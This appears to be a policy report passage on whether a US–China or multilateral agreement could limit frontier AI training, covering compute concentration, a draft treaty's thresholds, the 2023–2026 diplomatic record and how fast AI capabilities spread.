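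| Owners of large computing clusters | 5 own 71% of AI computing power | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle |
| Main chip designers | 5 | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| Makers of the most advanced AI chips | 1 makes nearly all | TSMC |
| Makers of the fast memory in those chips | 3 make most of it | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Makers of the most advanced lithography machines | 1 | ASML |

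The figure of 11 developers combines two lists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five American companies and no Chinese ones. It estimates how much computing power each company was using at the end of 2025, measured against the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading Chinese AI firms, which together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The total leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models but, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, appear to be well behind Google and Meta.

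All 11 belong to American or Chinese companies, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in one database. The chips are more widely spread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, which leaves around 18% elsewhere. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 18% would be about 3.6 million, twice what OpenAI was using. Those chips are spread across many countries, and American companies run some of them.

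Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their location. The five largest American owners increased their share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, and Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes computing power rented abroad and chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

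Companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud providers. The five American developers were using about 6 million H100-equivalents, or around 30% of the world total, which fits the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*. Much of the remaining computing power did other work, such as choosing which adverts and posts people see. The owners could switch some of it to training, so a limit on training would have to cover many data centres that do not train frontier models today.

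Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five main designers had shipped by late 2025, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing power in use. The five exclude smaller designers, such as China's Cambricon, which Epoch AI has since started tracking, and the start-ups Cerebras and Groq. The shares are based on the chips' specifications, which may not match their performance in practice.

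TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, mostly in Taiwan. Huawei's chips, which made up about 6% of the total in 2025, come from a separate supply chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Chipmakers can still produce less advanced chips with older machines, and the think tank MacroPolo lists SMEE, a Chinese company, as a manufacturer of those machines.

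The premise is therefore broadly right. A few companies from two countries build the leading models, and even fewer supply the most advanced hardware. But most of those suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so an agreement to control chips could need more parties than one that regulates developers. The concentration may also be temporary. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees significant uncertainty over whether advanced AI will remain a matter of two powers. Many more organisations could also train a model somewhat behind the frontier, and a limit with a margin of safety would have to cover them too.

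### A draft agreement with two governments in charge

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal that relies on this concentration. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. They want governments to stop anyone from building it until doing so is safe, which might take decades.

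Their draft limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The state reports the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

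The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10^23 operations. Leading developers already exceed these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict before training a model what it will be able to do, and because better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount of computation.

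Limits this low would affect far more than 11 developers. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that the draft uses as its standard. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in 23 days. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 prices, those chips would cost around $30 million, which many companies and nearly any government could afford. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At the same speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations.

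The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others. The council would decide by consensus, and each of its members could veto decisions by a technical body that ran the agreement from day to day. Any state could join the agreement, but only the council could amend it. Members outside the council could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but unlike ordinary members of the 1963 test ban, they would have no vote on amendments.

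Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They also think that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that its structure should reflect the two countries' power. But a limit on only those two countries would fail once developers elsewhere caught up, which Scher and colleagues think would probably take a couple of years. They therefore want as many countries as possible to join, and expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all of them. Members could own AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to them, so the draft combines the reward and the penalty in Verdier's model of nuclear recruitment. If export controls and sanctions failed, members could sabotage or even bomb the data centres of any state trying to build superintelligence.

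Even with only two members, the council would not always act quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. The draft bans research that would continue this trend. If the ban failed, the council would have to cut its limits by about two-thirds a year to hold capabilities steady. The head of the technical body could lower the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Because the council decides by consensus, either government could block a necessary tightening of the limits as well as a hasty loosening. Either could also block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, even one on its own territory, though the other would still have its own intelligence services.

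Agreement on the draft would also take time. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not exist, and they sketch a possible path in six stages. In the first, the two governments would make a joint declaration and share some information. In the second, they would exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only in the third. Negotiating time, as this report measures it, would exclude the first two stages, so it could be short even if the whole process took years.

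### Unequal positions, chips and Taiwan

The United States has a large lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, so China would have reason to refuse it. A common ceiling like the one in the draft would remove much of that lead, which Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks. Each government would prefer a different version of the deal, and Fearon's model predicts delay in that situation. Concern for relative gains would make both versions harder to accept.

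A government that expects to win a race also loses more by stopping. Werbach notes that the Trump administration subtitled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", whereas the Biden administration thought it could lead the race but not necessarily win it. He adds that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks, have military or intelligence value, and that neither government is likely to give them up.

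Chips give Washington leverage because Beijing wants more of them. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that at the two sides' first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese hoped to get export controls lifted. Singer thinks the United States should reject any deal that offers chips in return for safety commitments. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Each side therefore has a reason to hold out. If the governments negotiated over chips and training limits together, a dispute about one could delay the other, as happened when the INF talks were tied to missile defence.

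Smuggling would also complicate an agreement that required each country to declare its chips. Chinese companies would have to reveal any chips they had obtained in breach of American export controls. They would have a reason to hide them, so American officials would have grounds to doubt any Chinese declaration.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Beijing claims the island as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accept inspections under a separate arrangement. This might avoid a dispute over recognition like the one in 1963, but a crisis over Taiwan itself could still disrupt the talks.

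### Agencies without clear authority

Even if leaders in both countries wanted an agreement, their officials might struggle to negotiate one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The officials who know most about testing frontier models are usually not the ones with the power to make decisions about them.

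Within the US government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing frontier models, but it relies on voluntary arrangements with developers and cannot stop them from releasing a model. The White House removed the center's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its test results. The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director have more authority, but mainly over cyber matters. The dialogue with China came out of trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department has a small staff for the task and has not traditionally handled AI. An executive order in June set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities, but developers can decline to take part.

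Responsibility is just as scattered in Beijing. The Cyberspace Administration regulates algorithms and online content, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment. The security ministries and the military have their own interests. None of them is clearly responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks but cannot direct the others. The nearest Chinese equivalent to the American testing centre is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not, so the American centre has no obvious counterpart.

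A negotiation between two governments could involve a dozen or more agencies with conflicting aims, which might slow it much as extra parties would. Opposition within the American government also hampered the test ban talks of the late 1970s, but nuclear negotiators could rely on agencies that had worked on the subject for decades.

Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years. It predicts a mixture of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty. At the rate METR measured recently, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold to a hundredfold in that time.

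It is less clear how much of the delay the agencies caused. Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel ended mainly because generalists and diplomats ran it on both sides, without enough technical expertise or authority. But Singer says the American side did bring technical experts. The change of president in January 2025 is a simpler explanation, and the talks might have ended even with better agencies.

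### Whether 2026 offers better conditions

Just before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Singer wrote that it was a much better time for AI diplomacy than 2024. He argues that China has begun to take extreme risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results as similar to Anthropic's. AI models have also found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Singer expects Chinese models to gain comparable abilities soon, which would give both governments the same problem.

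Official positions have moved closer on some points. China's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of human control. Asia Society thinks this overlap could be an early agenda, because neither government wants other countries or groups to get such weapons. It also thinks technical experts are somewhat better placed to take part than they were in Geneva.

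There is some political support in Washington too. After the summit, Bessent said the two "AI superpowers" would discuss how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Semafor reported that James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported the talks and that Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to them. Another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared intellectual property theft. The senators' views did not divide along party lines, but three senators are too few to predict how the Senate would vote on a treaty.

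These changes make useful talks more likely, but they are weaker evidence that either government would limit itself. Keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists would let both countries go on building better ones. Singer wants narrow discussions about how to test models and considers a grand bargain on AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require American and Chinese companies to stop training models at the scale they already do. Scher and colleagues think leaders would accept that only if they came to see superintelligence as an extreme danger, and until then having only two parties would save little time.

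## What two-party and many-party AI talks have produced since 2023

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since late 2023. Over the same period, larger groups of states wrote an AI convention, set up two bodies at the United Nations and held four summits. None of this limited the training of frontier models, but it is the most direct evidence of how quickly two governments, or many, can agree on AI.

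### The US–China talks

| Date | Meeting | Months since the first | Promise | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Nov 2023 | Summit in Woodside, California | 0 | Government talks on AI risk | Agenda and dates |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials' meeting in Geneva | 6 | None | Whether to meet again |
| 16 Nov 2024 | Summit in Lima | 12 | Human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control |
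| May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | 30 | New talks on AI safety | Format and agenda |
| 23–25 Sep 2026 | Summit in Washington | 34 | A dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Summit in Shenzhen | 36 | Human involvement in military decisions | Which decisions |

These are political promises. None went to a legislature, and neither government has agreed to any way of checking that the other keeps them.

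Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later for one day. The two sides came with different priorities, published no joint text and never met in that format again.

The Lima statement went further. Because it limits what the two governments may deploy, it counts as a restraint agreement, though a very narrow one. The United States gave up nothing new by agreeing to it, since the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022. The statement also still allows many uses of AI in nuclear forces. For example, an officer with five minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning of an attack would arguably still be in control.

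The talks then stopped. Biden left office in January 2025, and the two governments did not reach another agreement on AI until the Beijing summit of May 2026, 18 months after the Lima statement. There they decided to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The former American officials Chow interviewed valued such talks mainly for what Washington could learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Talks can provide that information even if they produce no limits on AI.

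### The September agreement

US and Chinese economic officials did the preparation, and on 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began, they discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI (AFP, in eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described an exchange at that month's trade talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

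The White House announced the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own version the next day. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

The two versions give slightly different dates for the promised next exchange, "by November 2026" in the American one and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

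The channel has more important gaps. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that neither government explained what kind of incident would justify using it or what each would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company lost control of a model inside its own network, for example, Beijing could decide this was a domestic matter and still claim to be keeping the agreement.

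The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the new working-level contacts could stop problems from escalating (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). It also reported that the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis. Just before the fact sheet came out, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the presidents had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet added a promise to build a channel, which is still some way short of a formal agreement.

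Including AI in the trade talks has probably helped so far, because those talks already had senior officials and a timetable. It also means that trade disputes could delay the AI dialogue, much as the link to missile defence delayed the INF talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss, so they cannot have gone into much detail on AI.

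The main AI result comes from a television interview the next day, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then speaking of "major" military actions and operations. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the decision to start an attack, which would leave both armed forces free to build weapons that select targets by themselves.

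China's account supports neither version directly. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Xi may have meant this to include weapons. Even so, when only one side has described a promise in public, the other can easily interpret it as it likes. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

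A report that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI has less support and should count as unconfirmed. It appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary that does not list any of the guardrails. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account of the meeting or in the Reuters report of Bessent's interview. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

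The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting. The presidents still discussed AI safety, so the two governments can apparently keep small promises separate from the dispute over chips. A limit on training would be harder to separate from that dispute, because chips determine how much training each country can do.

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

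There is no confirmation that the November session took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had not happened, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. The think tank Brookings then advertised an online event for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two governments were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel, but the notice gives no result from either.

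A similar session in November would probably have become public, since China's commerce ministry announced the September session within days. Officials may still have met quietly, or they may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange.

The channel does not appear to be operating either. In his November speech, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 hotline took about ten weeks to negotiate, but ten weeks after the September announcement, Washington and Beijing have published no comparable details. Officials have another deadline in mid-December, when the presidents next meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

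### A binding convention with large exemptions

The only legally binding text came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its committee on AI first met in April 2022, after an earlier committee had spent two years on preparation. The organisation adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, after 25 months of negotiation, almost exactly the median for the eight multilateral conventions compared earlier.

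The convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by giving people a way to challenge decisions AI systems make about them. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed.

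The Council of Europe's AI convention would do little to restrain frontier AI even if every state joined. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research and development on systems not yet in use, which would include most training of new models. The rules apply fully to public authorities, but each party can choose how to deal with private companies. The American delegation, which had observer status, reportedly pressed for that flexibility. Such concessions helped win an American signature but removed the subjects that a restraint agreement would have to cover.

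The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By the end of 2025, 44 months after the first session, it had not taken effect. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it under a president who opposes international rules on AI.

### Summits and UN bodies

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after announcing it. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China both signed, two weeks before their presidents met at Woodside, so the first statement on AI risk that both governments endorsed came from a multilateral meeting.

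The declaration was not binding, and later summits built on it unevenly. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not join the ministers' statement, and the summit is better known for the pledges companies made there. In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 others, but it was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI.

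The United Nations worked more slowly and produced institutions. In September 2024 its members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly set up both 11 months later, in August 2025, and scheduled the dialogue's first full session for Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue lets governments exchange views, but neither can set rules, and both exclude military AI.

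President Trump widened this gap in November. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the same day as his talks with Xi, he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). While that remains American policy, no global convention can bind the United States, one of the two states that matter most. A bilateral deal is still possible in principle, because Trump's objection was to global rules. But his stated reason was that rules could hold AI back, and a limit agreed with China would do that too.

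### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted longer than any of these. States began discussing them informally in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of government experts first met in November 2017. The group works by consensus, so Russia, which opposes a new treaty, can block one.

In November 2019, after 24 months, the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The United States, China and Russia all accepted it. The principles have no legal force, and states have interpreted them very differently. China, for instance, has supported banning "unacceptable" weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only systems that nobody can switch off once they start.

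Since 2023 the group has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, with the question of whether it should be binding left open. It had not agreed on those elements by the end of 2025, more than eight years after its first session. The mandate's final deadline is the convention's review conference in November 2026. Frustrated governments have also taken the subject to the General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations in New York. Russia voted against. As with the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, moving to the Assembly avoids a veto but does not bring in the state that used it.

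### Whether two parties were faster

| Result | Counted from | Months | Legal force | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration | Announcement of the summit | 5 | None | Both signed |
| US–China statement on nuclear use | Woodside summit | 12 | None | Both agreed |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Beijing summit | 4 | None | Both agreed |
| UN panel and dialogue | Promise to create them | 11 | None | US later opposed the panel |
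| Principles on autonomous weapons | First formal session | 24 | None | Both agreed |
| Council of Europe convention | First formal session | 25 | Binding on parties once in force | US signed, China did not |

These figures are measured from different starting points, so small differences between them mean little. The best evidence that bilateral talks are faster is the four months between the Beijing and Washington summits, about a third of the time the United Nations took to set up its own dialogue and panel. But the UN resolution settled how many experts would serve, for how long, and when governments would meet. Washington and Beijing finished sooner partly because they left such questions open.

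Counting from May 2026 also makes the bilateral talks look faster than they were. Biden and Xi promised government talks on AI in November 2023, and the dialogue and channel took 34 months from then, more than half of which was the pause. Every bilateral promise came from a meeting between the two presidents, so the talks advance quickly when the leaders meet often, as they did in 2026, and can stop after an election. The UN process depended less on any one government and continued after the United States turned against it, though with less influence over frontier AI.

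Two subjects came up in both two-party and many-party talks, and the larger group reached a statement first each time. The Bletchley declaration came two weeks before the Woodside promise, and the guiding principles on autonomous weapons came seven years before the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. The Shenzhen understanding may prove more useful because the two presidents can follow it up directly, but it is no more precise than the principle they had already accepted.

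Two-party talks were therefore faster only on modest commitments, and only while both leaders were interested. Some of those commitments suit two states acting alone. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing, for example, needs no other state's consent, and a larger group might have spent months arguing over who should be connected to it. The many-party talks produced the only binding text, but it leaves out China and most of what a limit on frontier AI would have to cover.

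Neither the two-party nor the many-party talks have yet included a negotiation over such a limit. The results of 2026 belong to the first stage of the six-stage path that Scher and colleagues propose. American and Chinese delegations have not met to negotiate a text that would restrict training. The 36 months since Woodside are already longer than the median negotiating time on either list of arms treaties. Over those months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown about 35-fold even at METR's slower doubling time of seven months.

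## How the spread of AI capability changes the number of parties needed

When Presidents Biden and Xi promised talks on AI in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was still among the best models in the world. Fourteen months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download. In Epoch AI's data, R1 scored well above the original GPT-4 and took about a fifth as much computation to train. A few companies could still have kept GPT-4's abilities to themselves in 2023, but by early 2025 no agreement could have confined those abilities to a few companies.

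Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developers to others, can increase the number of parties a restraint agreement needs, depending on the agreement's aim. An agreement to slow the leading developers may need few parties for years, because only a few can lead at any one time, however good the rest become. But an agreement to prevent anyone from having a model that can break into a company's network unaided has to account for everyone who could build or obtain one, and their number grows as such models become easier to make.

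### How a capability spreads

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes *C* operations today takes *C*/6^*t* after *t* years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which matches the two-thirds annual fall in required computation that Scher and colleagues assume.

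| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations. The requirement falls to that level after about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate and 4.2 years at the threefold rate. Over those 2.6 years, the cost of enough H100 chips to finish the training in 23 days would fall from about $3 billion to the $30 million calculated earlier. If the number of operations per dollar also keeps growing about 1.3-fold each year, the cost would be nearer $15 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to these figures.

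Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis in which efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain, available to developers at any scale, was only 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year. Training on 1,000 chips today is large-scale by 2012 standards, so the annual gain for a developer of that size is probably well above 9%, though it could be well below sixfold.

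The price of using a model is a poor guide to the cost of training one. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Part of this decline comes from better hardware and companies' pricing decisions. Developers can also use 10 to 100 times as much computation in training to make a model about ten times cheaper to run, so a lower price may reflect a more expensive training run.

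Most actors don't need to train a model because they can download one. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why publishing weights is irreversible. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, others can copy the model to private machines and remove its safeguards.

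Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year, so people can soon run models of that capability without a data centre. It also reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. An agreement to prevent such attacks would have to bind developers before they published a model, because no group of governments could recall it afterwards.

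In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but they can also do it with a competitor's model without permission. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations against four Chinese companies. Anthropic, a competitor of these companies, attributes to them at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models by its own count, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 28.8 million of these to operators affiliated with Alibaba, all within about six weeks of spring 2026. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances, and that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the progress came from copying.

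Theft would give an actor the whole model without having to train it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Theft, open weights and distillation can only spread what a leading developer has already made, while chip sales and smuggling let others train their own models, including ones nobody has built yet.

### How far behind the others are

A capability lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and another actor matching it. Most of the lags below come from indexes that combine many benchmarks, because developers rarely run all the same tests. Epoch AI's index uses the method in Ho and colleagues' paper, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*:

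score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *α* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress. A model may be much closer to the frontier in coding than in biology, which a single number does not show.

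Raschka (2026) uses a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, uses its own set of benchmarks.

| Comparison | Source | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model against best American | Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
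| Best open-weight models against best closed | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier | CAISI | April 2026 | about 8 |
| Open-weight models on hacking tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models on hacking tasks | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 6 |

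Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lags may be more accurate. Estimates also depend on the date of measurement, because the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lags longer.

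AISI's tests come closest to measuring a fixed dangerous capability. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months before it. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company.

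Open-weight models may take longer to match the next advances. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models in April 2026, and it warns that its results do not predict when open-weight models will catch up. That summer, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found that it performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

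### How much time a pause would buy

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought a US–China agreement without wider enforcement would hold for a couple of years.

Six months is near the middle of the lags measured in 2026. But those lags were measured while the leader kept advancing, and a pause would also change how fast the others advanced. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They distinguish the abilities that Chinese developers create themselves from those they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means.

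Suppose the leader stops when a follower is *L* months behind. If the follower then makes the same progress at a fraction *s* of the leader's pace, it catches up after *L*/*s* months.

| Follower's pace after the leader stops | Time to catch up from 3 months behind | Time to catch up from 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's was | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months |
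| A quarter | 12 months | 28 months |

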